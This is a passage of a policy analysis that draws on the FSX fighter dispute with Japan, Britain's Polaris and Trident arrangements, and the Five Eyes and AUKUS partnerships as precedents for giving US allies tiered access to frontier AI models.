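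Bush kept the agreement but asked Japan to guarantee American companies 40% of the production work and to give firmer assurances about access to Japanese technology. He also withheld the source code for the flight-control computer, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Commerce officials feared that Japan would use the code to develop airliners, although most of the aerospace engineers who testified to Congress thought the F-16 technology on offer would be of little use for that. Congress passed further conditions, which Bush vetoed, and in September the Senate came within one vote of overriding the veto.

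Japan could either accept finished American flight-control software without the source code or write its own. It chose to write its own, though American industry expected this to add one to three years to the schedule and 10% to the development cost. In 1995 American officials told GAO that the software was the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, but the aircraft flew that year.

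Washington refused to share the flight-control code, which gave Japanese engineers a reason to learn the skill it had wanted to protect. They had some experience to build on, because Mitsubishi had already tested computerised flight controls on a modified trainer. An ally without that experience might have had to accept the American program. Likewise, refusing an ally a frontier AI model is more likely to produce a rival if the ally already has capable engineers and enough chips.

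### What the fighter cost

By June 1992 the estimated development cost had risen about 70% from the $1.1 billion expected in 1987, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992). American auditors couldn't determine the full amount because the agreements gave them no access to the Japanese contractors' cost data. In 1995 Japan's cabinet approved 130 of the aircraft, by then called the F-2. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) put the American share at about $1.2 billion for development work and an estimated $4.1 billion for production.

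Japan built only 94 production aircraft, the last in 2011, at around ¥12 billion each. That was about twice the price its engineers had promised for a domestic design. Cooperation with the Americans added to the cost, but the original estimate was probably far too low.

Washington got its companies a large share of the work, but it didn't get the lightly modified F-16 it had wanted. By 1993 Lorell considered the aircraft a virtually new Japanese fighter broadly based on the F-16. Japanese industry also gained experience in developing an advanced fighter, which the Pentagon had set out to prevent.

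### Protection, trade or Japan's own interests

Access to the American market explains most of Japan's concessions on chips. Tokyo faced large duties on a fixed date, and the American officials most concerned with the alliance generally argued for restraint. Irwin reports no threat to withdraw military protection.

The fighter dispute is harder to explain. Kurihara's account suggests that Japan gave way because it depended on the alliance, though a minister might prefer that explanation to admitting he gave in over trade. Lorell thinks Japanese resistance collapsed mainly because of the trade disputes and pressure from Congress. The timing supports him, since nearly two years of military arguments had failed to stop the project and Japan gave way within months of the tariffs and the Toshiba scandal. But the trade disputes alarmed the Japanese government more because it needed American protection.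 Lorell reports that Armitage's warning named no troops or treaty commitments that Japan would lose. That may have made the warning more believable, because Washington needed its bases in Japan.

Japan's own interests influenced what it agreed to. MITI gained authority over the chip companies, and some of its officials were reportedly pleased by the American tariffs because they made firms more obedient. Lorell thinks Japan chose the F-16 over other American aircraft mainly because it seemed the cheapest to modify. But Japan probably would not have given up its own fighter or accepted a 20% target without American pressure.

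### Limiting an ally's technology

The United States asked Japan to charge more for its memory chip exports and buy more chips from abroad, but not to stop making them. The FSX dispute is closer to a bargain over frontier AI because Washington wanted an ally to give up developing its own fighter. By then Japanese companies had spent years on the radar, wing and flight controls, and American pressure changed the official plan more than it changed their work. In *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* (1995), Lorell explains that Washington had pressed Japan's political leaders into a project that its military engineers opposed. The engineers then changed the F-16 as much as they could and kept American control to a minimum.

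A government that signed an AI pledge to avoid tariffs might have similar trouble with its own laboratories, although a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than whether a fighter was still "lightly modified". Disagreement in Washington also caused some of the trouble in the FSX dispute. The Pentagon wanted to give Japan enough F-16 technology to keep it from designing its own aircraft, while the Commerce Department and Congress wanted to hold that technology back. An AI bargain could run into the same conflict if one part of the American government promised an ally access to models and another restricted it. A new president or Congress could also reopen the terms after the ally had signed.

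### Resentment and later self-reliance

In 1989 some Japanese officials, executives and politicians thought the American demands over the FSX bordered on treachery. Japan's defence agency told Mitsubishi to suspend contact with the American manufacturer temporarily, and members of the governing party pressed for the fighter to use Japanese flight-control software. The chip agreement also caused resentment. After the United States complained again in 1993 about the foreign share of Japan's chip market, a MITI official said Japan would never again negotiate such an arrangement. A retrospective from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan still calls the 20% target "absurd".

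It is harder to show that resentment made Japan more self-reliant. Its engineers wanted to build their own fighter before the Americans applied any pressure, and the American and Japanese chip industries cooperated much more after 1986 than before.

In December 2022 Japan chose Britain and Italy, rather than the United States, as partners for its next fighter. The Diplomat (2022) called it extremely rare for Japan to choose a partner other than the United States for a major defence project. Earlier, when Japan was still considering American help, The War Zone's *Did America Just Miss Its Chance To Help Build Japan's Future Fighter?* reported that Japan was unhappy about how the aircraft would be upgraded, possibly because Lockheed Martin would control the software. Japan had raised a similar concern about the FSX in 1989, so that dispute may have influenced the choice. But both new partners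 are American allies, and Japan still buys the American F-35, whose software it doesn't control either.

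## British access to American nuclear technology: Polaris and Trident

American missiles have carried most of Britain's nuclear warheads since the late 1960s, and all of them since 1998. No other ally has had such close access to a strategic technology for so long, which makes Britain the obvious precedent for privileged access to AI. But the United States shared its weapon designs with Britain only after Britain had built nuclear weapons of its own, so this is an imperfect precedent for offering allies access in return for forgoing frontier AI.

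### How Britain lost American help

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 pooled British and American atomic research and barred either country from using the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt initialled a note agreeing to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan unless both sides decided to end it. Both documents were secret. After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 note because someone had filed it with naval papers.

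Congress knew about neither promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the American government from sharing atomic weapons secrets with any other country. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that he would have acted differently if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to a say in the use of the bomb. If a president privately promised an ally access to AI, the next Congress could similarly pass a law that blocked it.

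### Britain builds the bomb and gets help again

Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb and tested one off the Australian coast in October 1952. *British nuclear weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about 0.5% of GDP. Leicht's joint AI project would cost its founders a similar share of GDP each year for four years. Less than a month after the British test, the United States tested a 10.4-megaton hydrogen device, and Britain was behind again. Britain's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb, in May 1957, yielded only about 0.3 megatons, although the government claimed success. A test that November reached 1.8 megatons.

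Between those two tests the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Within weeks President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to relax the law. In the summer of 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The responsible committee explained that such an ally had to be able to make several kinds of weapon with its own laboratories, factories and test site, a standard that only Britain met.

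Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The text, published as the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), states that both countries have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Each would give the other the classified information it needed to improve its weapon designs. The United States would also authorise the sale of one complete submarine reactor, with fuel for ten years. The agreement forbids the transfer of finished atomic weapons, and neither side may pass on what it receives to a third country without permission.

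At the first meeting of British and American scientists in 1958, the Americans described the size, shape, yield and nuclear content of several weapons, according to minutes quoted in Dombey's *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*. A 1959 amendment let Britain buy non-nuclear weapon parts and trade nuclear materials. Over the next two decades, Britain sent 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium.

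Sputnik helps explain why Washington changed its mind in 1957, but not why Britain benefited so much more than other allies. Canada had also been a junior partner in the wartime project, but it chose not to build a bomb and got much less American help. The Government of Canada's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1959) opens in almost the same words as the British agreement, but leaves out the line about progress in atomic weapons. Canada later got American warheads for its air defences, but the warheads stayed in American custody. France also had to build its bomb before it received secret American help in the 1970s.

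Britain was also the larger ally and had airfields that American bombers needed, so its weapons were probably not the only reason for the difference. But British officials still describe those weapons as the basis of the arrangement. A Ministry of Defence official told the House of Lords that the agreement was "premised upon the UK's status as an independent nuclear power", according to the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). An ally that wanted the same treatment in AI would probably have a better chance if it built a good model of its own before asking for access.

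### Skybolt and Nassau

In the late 1950s Britain was developing its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, which was expensive and could have been destroyed on the ground by a Soviet attack before launch. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, an American missile to be launched from bombers in flight, and Macmillan agreed to let American submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. Britain cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon the following month.

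Skybolt did badly in early tests, and in November 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to cancel it. The United States had other new missiles, but Britain had staked the future of its nuclear force on Skybolt. In June McNamara had publicly called small independent nuclear forces dangerous and expensive, so many people in London suspected him of trying to end Britain's. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist whom President Kennedy asked to investigate, blamed the dispute mainly on muddle, since each government had waited for the other to propose a solution.

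Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas on 18 December. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt, but Macmillan didn't want a missile that the Americans had just disparaged in public. He asked for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and warned that his government could fall if he went home with nothing. State Department officials feared that West Germany would resent such a favour to Britain. Kennedy agreed anyway, on condition that Britain assign the submarines to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. According to the US Navy's history of the sale, the two leaders also hoped to develop a multilateral NATO force.

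A patron can evidently strand an ally without meaning to. Britain recovered partly because Kennedy had another missile to offer and wanted Macmillan to stay in office. Its bombers could also fill the gap for the six years until the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, whereas a ministry that lost its AI model couldn't wait that long for another.

Kennedy offered Polaris to France as well. According to Dombey, de Gaulle replied that the United States could not be trusted and that France had to make nuclear decisions for itself. The offer was also worth less to France, which had no suitable submarines or warheads. In January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, partly because he thought Britain was too close to Washington.

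### What Britain buys and what it makes

Under the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the United States sells the missiles without warheads, along with the equipment to launch and aim them, spare parts, training and technical documents. Britain provides the submarines and warheads. British missiles come off the same production line as American ones and must meet the same standards. Britain paid the same price as the US Navy, plus 5% towards research and development after the start of 1963, but nothing extra for earlier research. The agreement has no expiry date or termination clause.

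In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government arranged to buy Polaris's successor, Trident I. The Reagan administration then decided to bring forward the larger Trident II, and Britain switched to it to avoid depending on a missile that its supplier was phasing out. The UK Government's *Acquisition by the United Kingdom of the Trident II Weapon System* (1983) extends the Polaris terms to the new missile, with a fixed research contribution of $116 million in 1982 dollars.

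Legally, Britain bought its Trident missiles, though people often say it leases them. It owns a share of a pool held in common with the US Navy rather than particular missiles. British submarines collect missiles from an American base in Georgia and return them for servicing, and the next ones they receive may have been carried by American submarines.

| | Who provides it | If American support stopped |
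|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | Britain, with its own codes and equipment | No change |
| Submarines | Britain, with some American technology | They could still sail, but some parts would become hard to replace |
| Warheads | Britain, with American aeroshells and other non-nuclear parts | Existing ones would remain, but new ones would need substitutes |
| Missiles | The United States, which also services them | Those already loaded could fly until they deteriorated |

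Britain is developing a replacement warhead, Astraea, which West (2025) describes as sovereign in *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*. Dombey considers it unnecessary. In his view, Britain is replacing a working warhead because the US Navy wants a new one in the mid-2030s, and nobody in Britain helped choose the American specification. The Ministry of Defence would presumably answer that sharing design work saves money. The American timetable still strongly influences the British one.

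### How long Trident would last without American support

The Acronym Institute's *House of Commons Defence Committee Recommendations on Trident replacement* (2006) reproduces a distinction between independence of operation, which means that a country can fire the weapon without anyone's permission, and independence of acquisition, which means that it can also make the weapon. France paid considerably more to have both, while Britain settled for independence of operation.

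Britain appears able to use Trident independently of the United States. In its reply to the committee, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'[T]he UK Trident system is fully operationally independent of the US'* (2006), the government said that only the prime minister could authorise a launch. The submarines can operate without GPS, and the missiles don't use it. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* adds that the United States has no lock or veto that could stop a British launch.

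Estimates of how long Britain's Trident system would last without American help vary widely. BASIC's *UK's nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* reports that a British newspaper read the cross-party Trident Commission's 2014 report as giving the system months at best. The UK Defence Journal estimates that decline would take several years, perhaps a decade or more. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says that missiles go back to the United States every few years for maintenance. If the interval were six years and the due dates were evenly spread, half the missiles would be overdue after three years, and an overdue missile might still work. The shorter estimate is therefore plausible only if something else failed first, such as the supply of guidance parts or technical advice. Neither estimate comes with enough public evidence to check it.

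Britain might not have time to build a replacement, even with years of warning. Chatham House expects that developing a British missile would be slow and expensive, and points out that buying French ones would create a new dependence. Admiral Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, wants Britain to prepare to run its deterrent without American support. Forces News' *Nato faces risk of nuclear gap if US support wanes* reports that he also lists testing data and satellite communications among Britain's dependencies.

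Dependence on the United States hasn't made Britain follow American policy in every case. Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam while it was still waiting for its Polaris missiles, and the United States still delivered them. Wilson was careful not to condemn the war, though, and the missiles may have been one of his reasons.

### What Britain stopped building

Access to American technology largely ended British work on long-range missiles to carry nuclear weapons, but it didn't persuade Britain to give up the weapons themselves. After Blue Streak, Britain never developed another ballistic missile for its deterrent. The main exception to its reliance on American designs was Chevaline, a British upgrade to the front end of Polaris meant to get past Moscow's missile defences. It cost about £1 billion and remained secret until 1980. British governments still don't want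 to build an alternative. UK Defence Journal's *UK rejects calls for second British nuclear weapon system* reports that ministers recently turned down a proposal to explore one.

Britain stopped developing its own ballistic missiles because it could buy a good American one for much less than its own would have cost. This is a real form of restraint, although the Polaris agreement contains no promise to stop. Blue Streak, the British missile, had serious problems anyway, so access to American missiles probably did less to cause its cancellation than to remove the need for a successor.

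The British case suggests that generous access can stop an ally from duplicating the most expensive part of the work. An ally might license an American AI model and adapt it for its own armed forces, as Britain puts its own warheads on American missiles. But this would be of little use to a patron that feared any additional state having powerful AI, since American access helped Britain remain a nuclear power for over sixty years.

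### Whether the terms would suit AI

Some of the Polaris terms would address complaints that allies now have about AI. Britain got the same product as the US Navy, at nearly the same price and on the same production schedule. An equivalent AI agreement could reserve a share of computing power for the ally, so that demand from American customers couldn't reduce its access. The terms on research costs would be harder to copy. Washington could excuse Britain from the early cost of Polaris because American taxpayers had already paid it, whereas a private AI developer has investors who expect their money back.

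Possessing the missiles matters more than their price, because nobody in Washington can switch them off once a British submarine has left port with them, whereas a developer could cut off access to a model used over the internet. The closest AI equivalent to Trident would be a copy of the model's weights in the ally's own data centre, as in the licensing version of Belfield's partnership. The ally would have to guard the weights at least as well as the Americans do, the same standard the Polaris agreement sets for Britain's protection of classified equipment.

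Britain has also accepted a weaker form of access. It is buying F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, but Bowen, in *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’*, explains that the bombs will stay in American custody until Washington releases them. He supports the purchase but also wants Britain to acquire a second nuclear system of its own. Ordinary access to an American AI model is more like Britain's access to these bombs than its access to Trident.

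Even a copy of a model's weights would soon be outdated, whereas Trident II entered British service in 1994 and the US Navy expects to keep it into the 2040s. The most valuable part of an AI treaty would therefore be a right to new models. The Polaris agreement includes a comparable right, under which each side's later improvements are available to the other. But the United States would have to honour a similar clause for AI several times a year, and each time American officials could decide that the new model was too dangerous to share.

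The 1958 agreement allows that decision. Each side shares only what it judges will not be an "unreasonable risk" to its own security. The American directive that led Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026 rested on a security concern, so it could probably have satisfied a clause like this. A formal treaty would still help the ally in other ways. Under the original text, either side could stop the exchange of information only at the end of the first ten-year term or a later five-year term, and had to give a year's notice. A year would be long enough for an ally to set up a fallback model.

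In 2024 the two governments made the arrangement more permanent. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) shows that the amendment removed the 31 December 2024 deadline for American transfers of enriched uranium. The amendment took effect that November. The British official told the House of Lords committee that the United States had no comparable agreement with any other country, although it was starting to share submarine reactors with Australia. He accepted that the net effect was an American subsidy to Britain, but could not say how large. When a peer asked what would happen if a president objected to the imbalance, he said that would be a matter for future negotiation.

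The United States gains from the arrangement too, even if a president objects to it. In Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026), Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment lists as benefits British payments, a second centre of nuclear decisions that Moscow has to worry about, and bases that American forces used in the war on Iran. British scientists also check the work of American weapons laboratories, and are useful because they have designed warheads themselves. An ally that had forgone frontier AI could still test American models for faults, but its experts would find it harder to keep up with developers whose methods they had never used. The ally would gradually have less to offer in return for access.

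The nuclear arrangement involves only two countries, and the State Department's worry in 1962 about German resentment shows why it was hard to extend. If a dozen allies had copies of a frontier model, spies could steal it from any of them. Washington might trust one or two allies as it trusts Britain, and it would probably start with Britain. *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Tinline, 2026) argues that Britain can develop military AI without giving up either its autonomy or the American alliance. If so, Britain could choose whether to rely on the United States for military AI, a choice it no longer has for missiles.

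## Five Eyes and AUKUS as models of tiered access

Polaris and Trident went to a single ally. If the United States wanted to offer AI to a dozen allies, it would have to decide how far to trust each one. It already does this in two arrangements, Five Eyes and AUKUS. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AUKUS is a defence partnership between the United States, Britain and Australia, announced in September 2021. Under its Pillar I, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, including AI.

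### What the Five Eyes share

Five Eyes began with wartime codebreaking. British and American officials signed its founding agreement in March 1946 and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The agreement covers signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting other countries' communications. A clause quoted in National Security UK (2010) forbade either side to tell any third party that the agreement existed, and the two governments did not publish the text until 2010.

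The agreement made sharing the default. Each side would give the other its intercepted messages, translations and codebreaking methods, and could hold something back only if the other accepted the exception. In practice both sides keep secrets, and American agencies mark some documents as closed to all foreigners. The agreement also never covered other kinds of intelligence, such as reports from spies. But for the intelligence it does cover, an ally doesn't have to ask for each item or explain why it wants it.

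Sharing on this scale works only because all five countries protect the material in much the same way. The 1946 text required identical security rules on both sides. Staff need clearances that the other members accept, and the agencies use closed networks and post officers to each other's headquarters. An agency that receives a report needs the originator's permission to pass it outside the group.

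Countries outside the Five Eyes get less access. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has separate agreements with dozens of "third parties", which receive intelligence on particular subjects in return for something useful. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe two wider groups, often called the Nine Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes. The first adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the second also includes Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. According to one of the leaked documents, the NSA could spy on most third-party partners and often did.

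Five Eyes has admitted no new members since 1956. It never admitted West Germany, Japan or South Korea, whose nuclear restraint mattered greatly to the United States.

### New Zealand after 1985

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. The US Navy doesn't say which ships carry nuclear weapons, so in early 1985 the prime minister, David Lange, turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut off much of the intelligence it had been sending. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their 1951 treaty with Australia, but it didn't impose trade sanctions.

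New Zealand made its antinuclear policy law in 1987 but stayed in Five Eyes. The United States withheld many of its finished intelligence reports, but the signals agencies kept working together. In 1989 New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai, whose output its partners could use. The other members continued to share their own intelligence but couldn't pass on American material without permission. It is hard to establish how much New Zealand lost because most of the records remain secret. Relations improved slowly, and no American warship visited again until 2016.

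The United States withdrew its military guarantee from New Zealand and still didn't get the change it wanted. But New Zealand could more easily do without a guarantee because it had no enemy nearby. South Korea would probably have given way. Washington's choice of what to cut is more instructive for AI. It lost little by ending exercises, but ending the signals partnership would have deprived it of intercepts from the South Pacific. An ally in an AI arrangement would be safer if the Americans used something it supplied every day.

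New Zealand also had nobody to appeal to. The United States decided by itself how much to withhold and for how long, and the other three members had to adapt.

### The AUKUS export exemption

American companies normally need a State Department licence to send military equipment abroad, or even to send technical drawings or give advice about it. These rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, threatened to slow Pillar II, which covers fields including hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, quantum technology, AI, cyber and undersea systems (ASDNews, *Update on AUKUS Export Reform Progress*, 2024). Congress therefore told the department to exempt Australia and Britain once their export controls were comparable to America's. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS* describes the reform as depending on both allies emulating American controls. Britain published a matching licence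 on 16 August 2024, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2024).

The AUKUS licence exemption took effect on 1 September 2024. Under the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a transfer within the three countries needs no licence if its value is below the level at which Congress must be notified and the item isn't on the Excluded Technology List. Both parties must also be government departments, registered American companies or authorised users. To become an authorised user, a British or Australian organisation must accept American compliance conditions and pass government vetting.

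The long list of exclusions covers most missile technology, the F-22 fighter, cluster munitions, many classified electronic countermeasures, and classified parts of the F-35's engine. It also covers know-how for building crewed submarines, although building submarines is the purpose of Pillar I. Companies can still apply for licences for all of these. The department dropped a proposed exclusion for source code, which would have seriously hindered joint work on software.

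By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users, according to the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department checked licence requests for the two countries over three months and found that the list of excluded items would have ruled out the exemption for about 18% of them. Those requests took an average of 16.6 days to process. The 18% figure may understate the problem because it counts a request for a minor component the same as one for a submarine design. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the list included too many critical items and that Congress had intended only a handful, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024).

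American control continues after delivery. A British company needs US approval to send a third country an exempted item or anything it makes from American technical data. Several commenters argued that British or Australian approval should be enough, since both countries now had comparable controls. The US State Department refused, because a decision to export arms also involves foreign policy. In 2025 it also turned down a proposal for easier onward transfers to NATO and Five Eyes countries. The government of Canada, a Five Eyes member with an older exemption of its own, made no request, but when a commenter asked for Canada to be included, the department replied that Congress hadn't provided for it.

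In the 2025 rule, the US State Department responded to a commenter who imagined the Australian defence department hiring an American company to advise it about a sensitive electronic system, using only information that Australia had supplied. The State Department said that a classified service of this kind still needs a licence, even if no American hardware or data is involved, because it wants a say in how others use American expertise. An American AI model analysing an ally's secrets would raise the same issue with every query.

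### Slow results from Pillar II

At a trial in Wiltshire in April 2023, the three AUKUS countries ran drones and ground vehicles together, exchanged AI models, and retrained some of the models during flight. They have also worked on algorithms that process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to find submarines. These were small, specialised military models, and none of the countries shared a general-purpose frontier model.

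Progress after that disappointed almost everyone. In November 2025 Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that Pillar II had spread its people and money over too many ideas. Britain and Australia had agreed to concentrate on about four areas, which he couldn't name because they were classified. They were waiting for American agreement, which depended on a review of AUKUS that the Pentagon had begun that summer under Elbridge Colby.

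The review ended in December 2025 with the United States still in AUKUS. Newswav's *John Healey* reports that the review's stated aims included alignment with President Trump's "America First" agenda. For several months, two allies that had agreed on what to do couldn't start because the third was reconsidering the whole partnership. A delay of that length matters little for a submarine due around 2040, but an AI model the allies were waiting for could easily be superseded before such a delay ended.

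In April 2026 the Defence Committee called progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and said it was "rapidly losing credibility", as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). It also found too few British companies, particularly small ones, were using the export reforms. Lovegrove had separately told the MPs that small companies find it hard to provide the cleared staff and secure communications that defence work requires. The committee asked for a plan within six months for the three countries to recognise each other's clearances. Without that recognition, an engineer who goes to work for a partner may lose their clearance at home and have to reapply.

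A month later the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", sensors, weapons and other equipment for undersea drones. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* promises the first deliveries in 2027. The ministers also said they would shorten the list of excluded technologies. In October, Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) described a joint demonstration of crewed and autonomous systems. Five years after the launch, Edel's *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) compares the partnership to scaffolding that has yet to show it can bear weight. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) similarly credits it with useful mechanisms but predicts that people will judge it by what it delivers.

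In April 2024 the three AUKUS governments said they were considering work with Japan, and later that year they named Canada, New Zealand and South Korea as well. Until May 2025 Japan had no general system for clearing people in private companies to handle sensitive economic and technological information, which made sharing harder. Lovegrove was neutral about new partners. He said Japan, France or South Korea might bring something special, but that even three countries found it difficult to develop anything together. The Defence Committee wanted to put expansion on hold until the original three had produced results, and the ministers' statement of May 2026 announced no new partner.

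### What a frontier-AI tier would need

Belfield's partnership, like the F-35 programme, would sort allies partly by what they pay. Five Eyes and AUKUS sort them mainly by how well they protect secrets and what they contribute. An AI arrangement on those lines might have three tiers, for example:

| | Inner tier | Middle tier | Outer tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the model's weights | Restricted models, with reserved computing power | Ordinary commercial models |
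| Where the model runs | A guarded data centre in the ally's country | A secure site that the developer controls | The developer's normal servers |
| Who may use it | Cleared staff and vetted companies | Vetted organisations | Any customer |
| Passing results on | Free among members, with a few exceptions | Free for defensive use | Normal terms of service |

**Secure data centres** would be the most expensive requirement. A thief with a model's weights can do nearly everything its owner can, whereas a stolen intelligence report reveals its contents and perhaps how somebody obtained them. An ally would therefore need stronger protection for a frontier model than for most of the secrets it already handles. In 2024 Australia agreed to spend at least A$2 billion on a top-secret cloud that could be a starting point. A local subsidiary of Amazon will build it, and one aim is to help Australian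 agencies work more closely with American ones. But the cloud is meant for storing and analysing intelligence, and a large frontier model serving many users might need far more chips.

The data centre's location also matters to the ally. If its officials use a model on American servers, their questions reveal their government's worries. Members of Five Eyes may accept that. Germany, which learned in 2013 that the Americans had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, would have good reason to want its own site.

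AUKUS already vets users, but on a small scale. Its 700 authorised organisations are mostly in defence, while Britain alone has more than five million businesses. The same procedure could work for a model that finds software flaws, since its main legitimate users are security agencies, software companies, banks and utilities, but it couldn't bring general-purpose AI to a whole economy. Nationality would be another problem. Under the AUKUS rules, British or Australian citizens who also hold another nationality need a clearance roughly equivalent to the American "secret" level to receive classified equipment under a special exemption. AI laboratories employ people from around the world, and many of them would have to wait for clearances or work on something else.

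Rules for passing on a model's results would have to be much looser than existing American controls on military technology, which still apply to a part after someone builds it into another product. If AI were treated the same way, a British company that wrote its software with an American model would need Washington's permission to export the software, and hardly anyone would buy access on those terms. The controls would have to be limited to the model's weights, answers that could help train a rival model, and a short list of dangerous results.

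Even that list would cause problems. Suppose Britain uses a restricted model to find a flaw in software that runs German power stations. Under the Five Eyes rule on permission, Britain might have to ask the United States before warning Germany, and the United States might want to use the flaw for spying first. An agreement could let members warn anyone who needs to repair a flaw, perhaps after telling the other members, but intelligence agencies would resist it.

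Both precedents are weakest at **settling disputes**. The 1946 agreement let either side leave whenever it thought leaving would serve its interests. The AUKUS exemption is an American regulation that the State Department can rewrite. When a commenter asked the three governments to announce publicly whenever they removed an authorised user, the State Department replied that companies were responsible for checking the list.

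Allies have usually settled disputes over shared intelligence by giving way or waiting. In 2010 an English court ordered the release of seven paragraphs, based on American intelligence, about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner. American officials had warned that disclosure could damage intelligence sharing. Sharing continued, but in 2013 Parliament changed the law to stop courts from ordering that kind of disclosure again. The United States, which had the most intelligence to withhold, got its way just by issuing a warning.

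An AI agreement could do better, even though no panel could overrule a president. It could require written reasons for any cut-off, continued access to the previous model while a panel of officials from both sides reviews the decision, and a refund of what the ally had paid for computing power. If the panel found the cut-off unjustified, or the two sides couldn't agree within a fixed time, the ally's promise not to train frontier models could lapse. The main advantage of this remedy is that it would not need American cooperation.

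### Secrets without markets

Five Eyes was not meant to enrich its members, and the 1946 agreement barred either side from giving signals intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other consented. AUKUS does involve companies, but Lovegrove told MPs that its purpose is to jointly develop things that all three armed forces will use, not to get the Pentagon to buy British or Australian equipment. Neither arrangement addresses the hardest question about frontier AI, which is whether an ally's banks, drug companies and software firms get the same model as their American competitors on the same day.

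The AUKUS exemption covers defence equipment and services, so it might not apply to a commercial AI model, which is normally neither. British and Australian users lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everybody else. Tiered access that follows the existing pattern could therefore help an ally defend itself while leaving its economy as dependent as before.

Neither arrangement requires members to stop developing anything, and AUKUS comes close to requiring them to keep developing technology. Lovegrove thinks a good Pillar II project is one to which all three countries can contribute know-how. He agreed with an MP's suggestion that new partners should be admitted for their technology, not just their money and interest. An ally that had given up frontier AI would find it hard to meet that standard in that field.

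An ally that forgoes frontier AI might still contribute electricity, secure sites or specialised data. National Security UK mentions that Britain's listening station in Hong Kong was reportedly of particular use to the Americans during the Vietnam War, even though Britain's intelligence budget was far smaller than theirs.

Close partnership can also persuade a member to drop an expensive project without any pledge. In the 1980s Britain planned its own signals intelligence satellite, Zircon, but cancelled it in 1987, mainly because of the cost. It reportedly helped pay for American satellites instead, in return for a share of their time. This is probably the closest Five Eyes parallel to forgoing frontier AI. Britain could make that choice because it already trusted the Americans to let it use what they built, and because it kept its own codebreakers and listening stations.

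Japan, South Korea, Germany and France are outside the inner tier of both groups, and each is at least as likely as New Zealand to build frontier AI. If the United States gave its best access to the Five Eyes countries, it would reward some of the allies least likely to compete with it and give excluded allies a further reason to try. A published entry test would reduce that risk. Australia and Britain changed their export rules because Congress had specified the standard they had to meet, and Japan's new clearance system suggests that Japan would make similar changes to join a tier that offered worthwhile access.

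## How dependable allied access to American AI was in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and made no exception for its Five Eyes allies, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September it asked American companies to withhold new models from British safety testers. It reversed both decisions within weeks, but an ally thinking of relying on American AI would want to know why it made them and why it reversed them.

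The two decisions affected different kinds of access. Access for use lets a country's firms, hospitals and ministries work with a model. Access for safety testing lets government experts examine a model, usually before its release, to learn what it can do and how easily someone could misuse it. An ally can have one without the other. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, treats cyber defenders as a separate group because they use these models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

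### From Mythos Preview to the June order

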